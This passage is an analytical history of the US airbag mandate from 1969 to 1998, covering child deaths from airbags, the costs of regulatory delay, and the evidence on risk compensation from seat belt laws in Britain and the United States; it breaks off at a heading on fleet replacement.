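Manufacturers in the 1970s worried about children standing or leaning close to an airbag. In 1975 IIHS, which supported airbags, surveyed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found 123, nearly 3 percent, in positions where an inflating bag would hit them early. IIHS presented this as a reason to worry less, but the same share of the millions of children riding in cars nationwide would be a large number. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviewed the serious injuries in GM's original airbag cars. Many had occurred in minor or moderate frontal crashes that left the passenger compartment intact, and dummy and animal tests suggested that sitting close to the bag could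 have caused them.

The federal crash test increased the danger. It used a dummy the size of an average man and required the car to protect it without a belt at 30 miles per hour. An airbag that can stop a dummy that size in time has to inflate very fast, and it hits anyone who is too close.

Deaths attributed to airbags rose quickly once passenger airbags became common. The figures below, from Albaum, are running totals. IIHS reported the first two, and the third comes from NHTSA's crash investigations.

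| Date | Deaths attributed to airbags so far | Of whom infants and children |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 7 or 8 | 2 |
| March 1995 | 11 | 2 |
| June 1998 | 105 | 61 |

Thirteen of the 61 infants and children were infants, and ten of those were in rear-facing seats, which place a baby's head close to the air bag. Forty of the 48 older children were apparently unrestrained. Of the 40 drivers who had died by then, 30 were women, and 12 of those women were 5 feet 2 inches or shorter.

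Investigators found case by case that airbags were killing children, before the statistics showed it. A crash at 10 miles per hour should not kill anyone, so even without a control group, a single death in one is strong evidence that the airbag was the cause. A federal sample of 829 deployments, which IIHS analysed in 1995, had shown little sign of the problem, because 96 percent of the injuries from airbags were minor. In September 1996, IIHS confirmed it, finding that passenger airbags cut front-passenger deaths by 11 percent overall, but that among children under ten, deaths in frontal crashes were 33 percent higher than expected. NHTSA's own report estimated a 13.5 percent higher risk for children under 13, a figure the agency left out of its press release.

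NHTSA had begun with warnings. In December 1991 it advised parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag, and in October 1995 it told them to put all children under 12 in the back whenever possible. The warnings had limited effect. In a survey that IIHS reported in early 1996, 75 percent of households knew that a rear-facing seat was unsafe in front of an airbag, yet 23 percent of parents had travelled with an infant seat in the front.

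NHTSA allowed weaker airbags from March 1997, having proposed a cut in power of 20 to 35 percent. It went ahead even though it thought more unbelted adults might die as a result than children would be saved. Its administrator, Ricardo Martinez, later said "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". Most American 1998 models had the weaker bags. By late 1999 NHTSA had found fewer deaths from airbags in the newer cars and no statistically significant change in overall death rates. Two model years of data could have missed a small increase in adult deaths, but probably not a large one. From November 1997, people in defined risk groups could also apply to have an airbag on-off switch fitted.

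A permanent remedy took longer. In June 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule requiring airbags to protect people of different sizes. That autumn the agency proposed tests with dummies representing children aged one, three and six, a small woman and an average man. A bag could pass the child tests by staying folded or by inflating gently. The worst dispute was over NHTSA's plan to restore the 30-mile-per-hour barrier test with an unbelted dummy. Car makers and IIHS said it would bring back the powerful bags, while some consumer groups feared that weaker ones would fail to protect unbelted adults.

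NHTSA issued the rule on 12 May 2000, according to Hollowell, a former official of the agency. Congress had set the 2007 model year as the deadline for all new vehicles to comply, about thirteen years after the first reports of children killed by airbags. By June 1998, almost 47 million vehicles with passenger airbags were already on American roads, and the children in them still depended on switches, warning labels and sitting in the back seat for protection.

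## Mandate: the airbag rule from 1969 to 1998

The US Department of Transportation gave notice on 2 July 1969 that it might require airbags, but the requirement did not cover every new car and light truck until 1 September 1998. Justice White (1983) counted about 60 notices that the department had issued on the subject by then, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's opinion in the most important of the lawsuits. The rulemaking and lawsuits concerned a single regulation, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208. *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* (Kratzke, 1995) traces it from 1968, when it required only seat belts.

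| Period | Length | How it ended | What mainly held up the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1969 to July 1971 | 2 years | A final rule | Unfinished technology, disputes over timing |
| July 1971 to December 1976 | 5½ years | Secretary Coleman's decision against a mandate | The White House, an appeals court, Congress |
| December 1976 to July 1984 | 7½ years | Secretary Dole's rule | Two changes of administration, litigation |
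| July 1984 to December 1991 | 7½ years | An act of Congress | A slow phase-in that allowed automatic belts |
| December 1991 to September 1998 | 6½ years | Airbags in all new cars and light trucks | Lead time granted by Congress |

### 1969 to 1971: a deadline that kept moving

An airbag has about 40 milliseconds to fill, the time between the start of a crash and the occupant hitting the interior. By January 1968, Ford and a parts supplier, Eaton, Yale and Towne, had shown on test sleds that high-pressure gas could fill a bag that fast. Eaton's spokesman hoped to have a system ready in three or four years, but Ford's spokesman thought ten years was more likely. GM began selling cars with airbags six years later.

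The 1969 notice proposed a deadline of 1 January 1972, which was very optimistic. At a public meeting that August, Ford's chief body engineer tried to set off an airbag outside the hall, but it failed to inflate. GM reported that a bag had thrown back a dummy the size of a six-year-old with lethal force. Even so, the three largest American manufacturers supported the idea and asked for more time.

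Because the 1966 Act allowed only performance standards, the rule required "passive restraints" that would protect a dummy in a 30-mile-per-hour crash, without naming the airbag. Nearly everyone took this to mean airbags, but any device that passed the test was acceptable, and fifteen years later most manufacturers were planning to use something else.

The deadline slipped to January 1973, then July, then August. GM's president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and strongly backed airbags. In June 1970 GM proposed putting airbags in 150,000 cars in the 1973 model year and in every car by the 1975 models. When the rule became final in July 1971, the timetables of the regulators and the country's largest manufacturer were only about a year apart.

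### 1971 to 1976: Nixon, a dummy's neck and Coleman

Ford had already bypassed the regulators. On 27 April 1971 its chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met President Nixon in the Oval Office. Nixon secretly taped the conversation, and archivists later transcribed it under a court order in a lawsuit against GM, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*. Henry Ford warned that the new requirements could add as much as $700 or $800 to the price of a car within four years. Iacocca called shoulder harnesses and headrests "complete wastes of money". Nixon promised to look into airbags.

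Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) published the White House papers on what followed. Three days after the meeting, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman phoned Secretary of Transportation John Volpe to say the president wanted the order suspended. His reasons were that the industry had shown airbags were a bad idea and that its leaders were "basically our friends". Volpe thought this was a mistake but agreed to comply. The same day, another aide reported the department's estimates that airbags would save 600 lives in the first year and 5,500 in the tenth, when nearly every car would have them, and would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year by 1976.

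In October 1971 the department proposed to delay the requirement by two years, to August 1975. Until then manufacturers could fit seat belts with an ignition interlock instead. The White House had already cleared the date with the companies. Peter Flanigan, the assistant who handled the talks, told Nixon that the companies found it "entirely acceptable" but would complain in public anyway. Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon also wanted someone to ask Ford for a political contribution.

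The rule would probably have been delayed somewhat even without Nixon. NHTSA conceded in its notice that most companies could meet the 1973 date only with severe financial hardship, and Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House had suggested the interlock. But the White House's intervention showed manufacturers that the deadline was negotiable. Volvo complained in 1973 that the uncertainty might force it to throw away work it had already done.

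Most of the manufacturers had also sued, though GM had not. In December 1972 a federal appeals court in Ohio ruled for the regulators on nearly everything. The companies had argued that NHTSA could require only devices that were already fully developed, which would have ended the airbag rule, but the court held that Congress meant the agency to push technology forward. However, the judges found by two votes to one that the crash test was not objective, because the dummy's neck was not flexible enough and nothing specified how to build its head. The court sent the rule back to the agency to fix this.

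By August 1973, NHTSA had added a better dummy, which GM had helped develop, to its rules. Eight months was quick for a federal agency, but GM said it was too late to tool up and cut its plans for airbag cars from 100,000 to 50,000 for the 1974 model year and from a million to 100,000 for 1975. Cole's support for the mandate had weakened by then, so the timing of the dummy may have been partly an excuse.

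Drivers of 1974 cars hated the interlock. Congress banned it in October 1974 and gave itself 60 days to veto any future standard that required more than seat belts.

William Coleman, who became Secretary of Transportation in 1975, had that veto very much in mind. In April 1976 James Gregory, the head of NHTSA, recommended requiring passive restraints for drivers from the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later. Coleman agreed with nearly all of his premises. He thought that airbags worked, were reasonably priced and, with other passive restraints, would prevent 12,000 deaths a year. But he expected the public to reject them and Congress to strike down the rule after the industry had wasted about $600 million.

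On 6 December 1976 Coleman chose the demonstration instead, with 500,000 cars over two years. Two days before President Ford left office, the department announced its agreements with the carmakers. Ford Motor Company would build 140,000 cars with driver airbags, and GM would set up capacity for 300,000 airbag cars. Coleman gave in to the companies' demand for a clause that ended the agreements if the department ever proposed a new rule, which the incoming administration was likely to do.

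Albaum concludes that Coleman and Gregory both somewhat overestimated public resistance. In an IIHS survey, about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them. But GM had sold few airbag cars, and only 3 percent of people who bought its 1975 Oldsmobiles had chosen the option. Price was a large part of the reason, since 1 percent of people said they would have a great deal of interest at $300 and 33 percent at $100. Dealers also discouraged buyers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried to buy an airbag car.

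### 1976 to 1984: three administrations and the Supreme Court

Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, dropped the demonstration within months. His 1977 rule required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Congress did not use its veto, and an appeals court upheld the rule in 1979.

The Reagan administration took office in January 1981. In February Andrew Lewis, the new Secretary of Transportation, reopened the rule, citing the industry's economic difficulties. In April the department put off the first deadline by a year, and in October it rescinded the rule.

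NHTSA's reasoning was better than the politics might suggest. The agency still thought airbags worked. But in 1977 it had expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags and 40 percent to have automatic belts, which are attached to the door and wrap around the occupant as it closes. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent of cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and drivers could leave them detached for good. The agency said it could not count on even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and the rule would cost about $1 billion.

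State Farm, an insurer, and a trade association of insurers sued. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them.

The manufacturers argued that a court should treat dropping a rule like declining to make one, which courts rarely second-guess. Justice White rejected this because the 1966 Act treated "establishing" and "revoking" a standard alike. An agency may change its policy, but it has to examine the relevant data and explain why its conclusion follows from them.

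NHTSA had failed to do this for airbags. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and leave airbags as a way to comply. The agency might have had good reasons to reject this option, but it had not discussed it at all. Its lawyers offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. White refused to consider them because a court must judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. All nine justices agreed on this part.

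The justices split five to four over automatic belts. Someone has to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts some of the time, and Justice White thought inertia would turn many of them into regular users. The four dissenters thought the agency had explained its doubts well enough.

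The ruling did not require airbags, and the agency could still have dropped the rule by giving better reasons. But the administration now had to put its case against airbags in writing, even though its own experts had been saying for years that airbags worked.

### 1984 to 1991: Dole's condition

Elizabeth Dole, the next secretary, announced on 17 July 1984 that each manufacturer would have to install passive restraints in 10 percent of its 1987 cars, 25 percent of its 1988 cars, 40 percent of its 1989 cars and all of its 1990 cars. During the phase-in, a car with airbags counted as one and a half cars toward these quotas.

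She added a condition that the federal rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat belts by 1989. In *Air Bag Decision*, Nader called this a "search and destroy mission against air bags", because anyone who campaigned for a state belt law would also be working to end the federal rule. He warned that some 75 million Americans could end up with neither a belt law nor the federal rule. He also objected that the rule left out light trucks, vans and jeeps, which made up a quarter of the market.

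The department's own figures partly supported the condition. In 1976 it had estimated that 70 percent belt use would save about as many lives as airbags, for much less money. But laws covering two-thirds of the population would not have produced 70 percent use. After Ontario passed its law, belt use settled between 51 and 66 percent. If 60 percent of people wore belts in states with laws and 15 percent elsewhere, the national rate would have been 45 percent. By the 1976 estimates, that would have saved about 7,800 lives a year, compared with 12,100 for airbags.

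State Farm sued again. An appeals court ruled in September 1986, the month the phase-in began, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The rule survived, and the states never met Dole's condition. According to a later Justice Department brief, manufacturers could still choose between automatic belts and airbags.

### Why the opposition gave way

That choice probably did more than anything else to end the fight. Companies that had refused for fifteen years to install airbags could comply with a cheap automatic seat belt, so they had much less reason to go back to court. Car buyers could then compare the two, and according to Albaum, airbags won because customers believed they were safer.

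Chrysler, by then run by Iacocca, changed its mind most visibly. It put driver airbags in its entire American-built 1990 line and advertised them heavily. In *Airbags and Nixon*, Nader describes Iacocca beaming as he accepted a safety award named after Allstate, the insurer that had campaigned for airbags since the early 1970s. Iacocca said airbags had "flat out saved people's lives".

Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, found that Mercedes and Chrysler improved their overall image by adopting airbags early. Published crash ratings, belt laws and television advertisements featuring two crash-test dummies also led buyers to pay more attention to safety.

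Insurers had the money to keep pressing for airbags from one administration to the next, and they had a strong interest in reducing injuries because state regulators had been holding down their premiums. Allstate bought cars with airbags for its own fleet and offered a 30 percent discount on medical cover for cars that had them. Without State Farm's lawsuit, the 1981 rescission of the rule would probably have stood.

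On 18 December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a highway bill that replaced the choice of restraints with an airbag requirement and extended it to light trucks. According to Frontline, safety advocates gave up rules on rollovers in sport utility vehicles to get it. By then the law mostly required what the market was already doing.

Airbags spread largely through market demand in Europe, Canada and Australia. But Albaum points out that buyers there wanted them because of their good record in the United States, and most of that record came from cars built under Dole's rule. The only American trial without a mandate was GM's, which ended after three model years.

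### The case against airbags

Manufacturers argued most often that airbags cost too much. In 1971 Ford estimated that front airbags would cost $100 a car, and NHTSA estimated half that. By 1975 GM's estimate was $218, which it predicted would cut new-car sales by 5 percent and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs. Abeles found that industry tended to overestimate future costs, sometimes deliberately, by assuming small production runs, while government and advocates often underestimated them. Costs fell steeply as production volume rose, and the effect on sales was negligible. A California agency preparing rules on car emissions paid for the study and had an interest in showing that regulation is affordable, but that interest does not easily explain the sales figures.

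Even the costs that alarmed the White House in 1971 would probably have been worth paying. In 1972 NHTSA valued a death at $200,700 and an average injury at $7,300, far below the values regulators use today. The department expected 5,500 fewer deaths and 200,000 fewer disabling injuries a year once every car had airbags. At NHTSA's values, those reductions would be worth about $2.6 billion a year, against a cost of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. However, more than half of that benefit comes from preventing injuries, and the injury estimate was based on very little evidence.

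The opponents had a stronger case when they said that belts were cheaper than airbags and, if people wore them, better. In 1973 four GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent of the victims, and airbags alone 18 percent. An Allstate actuary objected that the sample contained too many severe crashes. But later data from real crashes support the engineers' ranking, and their 18 percent estimate for airbags was, if anything, too high.

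Seat belts were the better safety measure if people wore them, but fewer than one in five did, and the department could not make them. No state had passed a belt law by 1976, and Congress had cut the money meant to encourage such laws. Coleman doubted that the federal government could persuade the states to pass them. The manufacturers had no way of getting people to wear belts, at least until 1984.

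They were also right that the technology was immature. GM and Ford knew by 1970 that an inflating bag could kill a child who was too close. The 61 child deaths counted by mid-1998 amount to about 50 a year for every 100 million vehicles, if the fleet with passenger airbags grew steadily over five years. The rate would have been higher in the 1970s, when IIHS found only 7 percent of children properly restrained. But even ten times the rate would mean 500 deaths a year, far fewer than the lives airbags would have saved. Engineers could also fix the design problem that caused the deaths, and NHTSA eventually stopped issuing regular counts because the number had fallen to nearly zero.

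### What the delay cost

Official forecasts of the lives that airbags or other passive restraints would save varied widely, and most of them were too high.

| Source | Year | Lives saved a year with every car equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, to the White House | 1971 | 5,500 |
| NHTSA, for the Adams rule | 1977 | about 12,000 |
| NHTSA progress report | 1980 | 9,000 |
| NHTSA's later estimate for frontal airbags, cited by IIHS | 2019 | 4,330 |

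The last row is an estimate for a fleet that actually had airbags. Cars were safer in 2019 than in 1980 and far more people wore belts, but a rough check using 1984 deaths gives a similar answer. Cutting Kahane's 34,935 potential deaths for that year by 8 to 16 percent, the range of the early evaluations, would save 2,800 to 5,600 lives. The first forecast, made before anyone could buy an airbag, was closer to these estimates than the next two.

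The number of lives airbags save each year rises as new cars replace old ones, then levels off. If the whole rise starts a year later, the total number of lives eventually lost equals the number saved each year at the final level, however steep the rise. Each year of delay therefore led to roughly 4,300 to 5,500 additional deaths.

Engineering accounts for roughly 6 to 12 of the 29 years, and politics and law for the other 17 to 23. In 1975 Ford said it would take 52 months to put passive restraints in all its cars, and GM said 48. Both companies opposed the rule, so they had no reason to understate those figures. Counting 52 months from the final rule of July 1971 gives late 1975, a little over six years after the first notice. Counting from Coleman's statement that airbags worked gives April 1981, about 12 years after the notice. The 12-year figure is a generous allowance for engineering,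 because political delay had left suppliers without orders, and by 1975 they had stopped production work.

Fewer lives were lost than those years imply, because airbags spread before the law required them. In mid-1998, 47 million vehicles had passenger airbags. That equals about three years of sales, as if every new vehicle had had them since 1995, and driver airbags came earlier. Measured from 1981, the real delay was about 12 years and led to the loss of 52,000 to 66,000 lives. Measuring from 1975 adds five or six years and another 23,000 to 30,000 lives.

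These totals assume that a mandate would have produced airbags, but no rule required them until 1991, and the one that Lewis scrapped would have produced mostly detachable belts. By Coleman's figures, each percentage point of belt use saved about 165 lives a year. If automatic belts had raised use by 13 points, the level at which an appeals court took the rule's benefits to equal its costs, scrapping the rule led to about 2,100 more deaths a year. If they had raised it by five points, which the agency would not promise, the figure was about 800. The larger loss came between 1971 and 1976, when GM had a factory, a timetable and a president who wanted to sell airbags.

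## Risk compensation as an argument against safety mandates

Opponents of the airbag rule mostly complained about its cost, and few denied that airbags protected people in a crash. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, went further, arguing that safer cars might save no lives on balance because people would drive them less carefully. If he was right, the long delays over airbags and seat belts caused few or no deaths.

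### How a seat belt could kill a pedestrian

The argument is that drivers weigh the time saved and the fun of driving fast against the risk of being hurt in a crash. A seat belt reduces the harm they would suffer, so they will drive a little faster, a response researchers call risk compensation. Some of the extra crashes will kill pedestrians and cyclists, whom the belt does not protect. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber, though it is usually named after Peltzman.

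In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) distinguish the direct effect of wearing a belt, a better chance of surviving a crash, from the indirect effect, an increase in crashes. Only the indirect effect reaches people outside the car, so their deaths are the best place to look for compensation.

Suppose belts cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by a fraction *E*, and careless driving increases crashes by a fraction *c*. Occupant deaths are then multiplied by (1 − *E*)(1 + *c*), and deaths outside the car by (1 + *c*). In Cohen and Einav's data, roughly 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. The table is calculated as if none of these occupants wore belts and everyone then began wearing one that is 45 percent effective.

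| Response of drivers | Increase in crashes | Occupant deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19,250 | 5,000 | 24,250 |
| Partial offset (an example) | 10% | 21,200 | 5,500 | 26,700 |
| Full offset | 65% | 31,750 | 8,250 | 40,000 |
| Fixed target risk | 82% | 35,000 | 9,100 | 44,100 |

Peltzman found a full offset. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with his theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that each person has a fixed target for their risk of being killed and adjusts their driving to return to it. Belted drivers would have to crash 82 percent more often to return to their old risk, so a strict reading of Wilde predicts that seat belts increase total deaths.

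Both extreme versions of the argument require crashes to rise by at least 65 percent, which would be hard to miss in police and insurance records. A 10 percent increase is much harder to detect, but it would reduce the number of lives that belts save by only about 15 percent.

### Peltzman's regression

Peltzman studied the first federal auto safety standards, which mainly required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. He fitted a regression to annual death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the standards, using variables such as income, drinking, driving speed and the share of young people, and then projected the death rate through 1972. The actual rate was close to the projection, but fewer occupants died than expected and more people outside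 the cars did. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) criticized the published totals Peltzman had used and his idea that drivers have a "demand for risk". *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) re-examined the studies that had found the regulations saved no lives and showed that this finding depended on how the regression was set up.

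By Kahane's count, all vehicle safety technology saved fewer than 5,000 lives a year as late as 1983, and it probably saved even fewer in 1972, when many older cars were still on the road. More than 50,000 people a year were dying in traffic, so Peltzman was looking for a change of less than 10 percent. He built his forecast from nineteen annual figures, and such a forecast can easily be wrong by that much. His result is therefore weak evidence against the large savings that advocates had promised, and almost no evidence against modest ones.

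National totals also mix cars that met the standards with cars that did not. Robertson's *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) separated them, using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. If safer cars made people drive worse, the regulated cars should have hit more pedestrians and cyclists, but they hit somewhat fewer. Robertson's estimate of 37,000 lives saved over the period looks too high, though, since it is about twice what Kahane's figures imply.

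Peltzman's work got plenty of publicity. *Business Week* focused on it in a June 1975 article, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a longer version that December. But it does not seem to have delayed the airbag rule, since Coleman still believed airbags worked when he rejected a mandate a year later.

### Adams, Isles and the vote of 1981

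By 1981, 23 countries had seat-belt laws, but Britain did not. That January John Adams, a geographer at University College London, published a comparison of 18 countries that had over 80 percent of the world's cars. In most of them, road deaths fell sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and they fell further in the countries without belt laws. Adams's explanation, repeated in *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (1982), was that "protecting car occupants from the consequences of bad driving encourages bad driving".

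The comparison was fragile because countries differed in how much their traffic fell, how strictly they enforced their laws and what else they changed at the time. Much also depended on the starting year, since some countries passed laws in 1973 or earlier. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a group that grew out of the campaign for a British law, later compared 21 countries over ten years and took 1970 as the proper starting point. Deaths rose by 6.6 percent on average in countries without belt laws and fell by 17.8 percent in countries with them. PACTS was not neutral, but a result that changes sign with the starting year is weak evidence for either side.

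Adams's paper reached Parliament within months. On 28 July 1981, Parliament debated a House of Lords amendment that would allow the government to make seat belts compulsory (Hansard, 1981). Ivan Lawrence, a Conservative who led the opposition to the amendment, said he was "overwhelmingly in favour" of wearing belts but objected to the state making criminals of people who endangered only themselves. The weakness of this argument had been the number of lives a mandate was expected to save, and Adams gave him grounds to say that the number might be zero.

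Supporters of a mandate sharply criticized the thesis. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents had written to every MP calling it "unproven". David Ennals, a former health minister, said that some of Adams's comparisons were between two years even though the law was not yet in force in the second. Roger Moate asked whether builders should give up their safety helmets as well. Norman Fowler, the Secretary of State for Transport, called Adams's hypothesis "dubious and not proven", though he thought Adams was right to challenge the official estimates of savings.

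No one in the debate, including Fowler, mentioned that Fowler's department had tested Adams's claim. J. E. Isles had examined eight of the European countries and found no detectable change in road death rates after belt laws. His report was dated April 1981, more than three months before the debate, but Adams writes in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report* that it stayed unpublished until *New Scientist* disclosed it in February 1985. In October 1981 a member asked for a study of countries with belt laws. Hansard records that Fowler's successor, David Howell, replied that the department had "already studied seat belt wearing experience in other countries" and that further studies would add little.

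Isles also estimated that pedestrian injuries had risen after the law in all eight countries, by about 11 percent. He put the chance of this at one in 256, which assumes that the countries were independent and that a rise was as likely as a fall. But they all passed their laws between 1973 and 1976, when traffic fell in the oil crisis and then recovered, so one shared cause could have produced all eight rises. The report was poor evidence that belt laws did harm, but MPs should have had it, because it was also evidence that the department's forecast of up to 1,000 lives saved a year was too high.

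### What the argument did to the timetable

The House accepted the amendment by 221 votes to 144, with Fowler on the losing side. Adams doubted that his paper had changed a single mind, and the dates support him. PACTS counted 13 failed attempts by backbenchers before that night, nearly all of them before Adams published anything. Ennals said the Commons had voted in favour four times in six years, three times by majorities of about 100. Opposition from a large minority, who objected on grounds of liberty and were good at using up parliamentary time, explains the delay better than the risk compensation argument does.

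Motorcycle helmets came up in the same debate as a precedent, since Britain already required them. Lawrence said that two wrongs did not make a right. Fowler thought the helmet law was the closest analogy but much easier to enforce. Neither argued that helmets made motorcyclists reckless.

The amendment contained an unusual clause under which the rules would lapse after three years unless both Houses renewed them. Fowler recommended the clause to both sides as a way to check their theories. The law took effect on 31 January 1983. The share of drivers and front passengers wearing belts, which had never exceeded 40 percent, rose at once to about 95 percent. Because few countries have changed behaviour so much in one day, Britain became the best available test of risk compensation.

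### Britain after January 1983

The government asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent analysis. *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986) describes how they modelled monthly casualties with a trend and a seasonal pattern that could both shift gradually, then estimated the sudden change when the law began. Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, reported their results for people killed or seriously injured. The second column below gives the figures for deaths alone that Lawrence used in the January 1986 debate on making the law permanent.

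| Road users | Killed or seriously injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | −23% | −18% |
| Front passengers | −30% | −25% |
| Rear passengers | +3% | +27% |
| Pedestrians | −0.5% | at least +14% |
| Cyclists | +5% | more than +40% |

The changes for the last three groups in the first column are not statistically significant. The second column looks like risk compensation. The cyclist figure covers only those killed in collisions with cars, and Gary Waller, another opponent, noted no such rise in deaths caused by heavy goods vehicles, whose drivers the law did not cover. This is the best evidence for compensation in the British data.

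Durbin and Harvey rejected that explanation because worse driving should also have injured more people, and it had not. They called the rise in rear-seat deaths "an unexplained mystery". Opponents replied that police records missed most serious injuries to cyclists, 59 percent by one official estimate, but this would hide an increase only if the police had started missing a larger share. The government attributed the rear-seat deaths to people sitting in the back to avoid the belt, but that should also have increased injuries.

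A full offset is hard to reconcile with either column. Lawrence himself assumed that crashes had not increased when he asked why so many more people were dying in back seats.

Some of the fall in road deaths credited to the 1983 seat-belt law was probably due to the new breath-testing machines that police got the same year. Deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. fell by 23 percent, while driver deaths at other hours fell by only 3 percent, and belts should work equally well at any hour. The minister, David Mitchell, replied that the fall began in February, when the belt law started, and that the machines came in May. This timing shows that belts had some effect, but not how large it was.

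Mitchell estimated that the law saved 450 to 500 lives a year if it had no effect on other road users, and at least 200 if it caused all the additional deaths among them. In the second case, compensation cancelled 55 to 60 percent of the benefit. The raw counts of people killed or seriously injured suggest a much smaller offset. According to Hansard (1985), 11,110 fewer car occupants were killed or seriously injured in the 20 months after the law than in the 20 months before, while cars killed or seriously injured 2,352 more pedestrians and cyclists. Even if belts caused that entire increase, it offset 21 percent of the reduction among car occupants.

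Adams later argued for risk compensation in *Seat belts: another look at the data*, which showed that the ratio of pedestrian and cyclist deaths to car occupant deaths rose from 0.81 to 1.00 in 1983. It would have risen by the same amount if occupant deaths had fallen by 19 percent and nothing else had changed, so the ratio alone is not evidence of compensation.

Parliament made the law permanent by 217 votes to 25. Mitchell, who had once doubted the principle of compulsion, said the evidence had persuaded him. The cyclists' organisations asked MPs to vote against the law. Barry Sheerman, a supporter, blamed 2,000 deaths on those who had blocked it for ten years. That figure is the minimum estimate of 200 deaths a year multiplied by ten.

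### American states

American states passed their seat belt laws one at a time from December 1984, which gave researchers many smaller natural experiments. In *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988) found 8.7 percent fewer deaths among people in front seats and no change in deaths among people outside the car.

Some other studies found that places and years with more belt use had more deaths. Cohen and Einav explain that this can mislead because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so danger raises both belt use and deaths. They therefore used only the changes in belt use that came from new laws, with data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They reproduced the earlier findings of compensation, but these disappeared after this correction. More belt use reduced occupant deaths and had no significant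 effect on deaths among other people.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 NHTSA had estimated.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data through 2019 and newer methods. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for being unbelted, reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. In their main estimates, they again found no effect on deaths among people outside the car. A few alternative versions showed an increase, such as when they gave more weight to populous states, so the question is not completely settled.

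These studies could have missed some risk compensation. Cohen and Einav found that a primary law raised belt use by about 22 points, from an average of about 30 percent in states without a law. With belts that are 45 percent effective, occupant deaths should then fall by 11 percent. They fell by only 5 to 9 percent, so between a fifth and a little over half of the expected benefit is missing. A rise in crashes of only 3 to 7 percent would account for all of it, and an increase that small in pedestrian deaths could easily go undetected in state figures.

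Another explanation for the gap is that the most dangerous drivers are the last to buckle up. Fowler told the Commons about a study in New South Wales in which the 20 to 25 percent of drivers who did not wear belts accounted for 80 percent of front-seat deaths. Belts would explain part of that, but if they cut the risk by 45 percent, the unbelted drivers must still have been getting into deadly crashes at about seven to nine times the rate of the others. A law that mostly persuades careful people will save fewer lives than the formula predicts, even if nobody drives any differently.

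### When compensation is likely

People can only compensate for protection they notice, and they have a reason to do so only if riskier behaviour benefits them. Better brakes meet both conditions, because drivers feel them at every stop and can save time by braking later. Brakes are therefore among the more plausible cases of compensation, although Moate mocked the theory by suggesting that it was an argument for abolishing them. Drivers are unlikely to compensate for an energy-absorbing steering column, since few know they have one.

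Seat belts fall in between. Drivers notice the belt at first, but after a few weeks wearing it is a habit. As Lawrence said, a harness lets rock climbers attempt routes they would otherwise avoid. A seat belt does not make a car faster or easier to control, and a belted driver still has good reason to avoid a crash that would wreck the car or hurt somebody.

Risk compensation most likely offsets between zero and a quarter of the direct benefit of seat belts. An offset of half is possible, but only under pessimistic assumptions about the British deaths or the American shortfall, and no good study supports a full offset. NHTSA calculates the benefit of belts by comparing people in crashes, so its figures cannot account for additional crashes caused by riskier driving. The estimate that about 3,200 lives were lost for each year American belt laws were delayed therefore assumes no compensation.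 With an offset of a quarter, it would be about 2,400.

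## Getting a fix into vehicles: fleet replacement, recalls and over-the-air updates

Replacing the vehicle fleet takes decades. Fourteen years after airbags became compulsory in new light trucks, 9 percent of the light trucks on the road still had none. Drivers of older vehicles get new protection when they buy a newer one or take theirs in for repair. If software can fix the fault and the car has an internet connection, the manufacturer can also send an update, which can arrive in days.

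### Waiting for old cars to disappear

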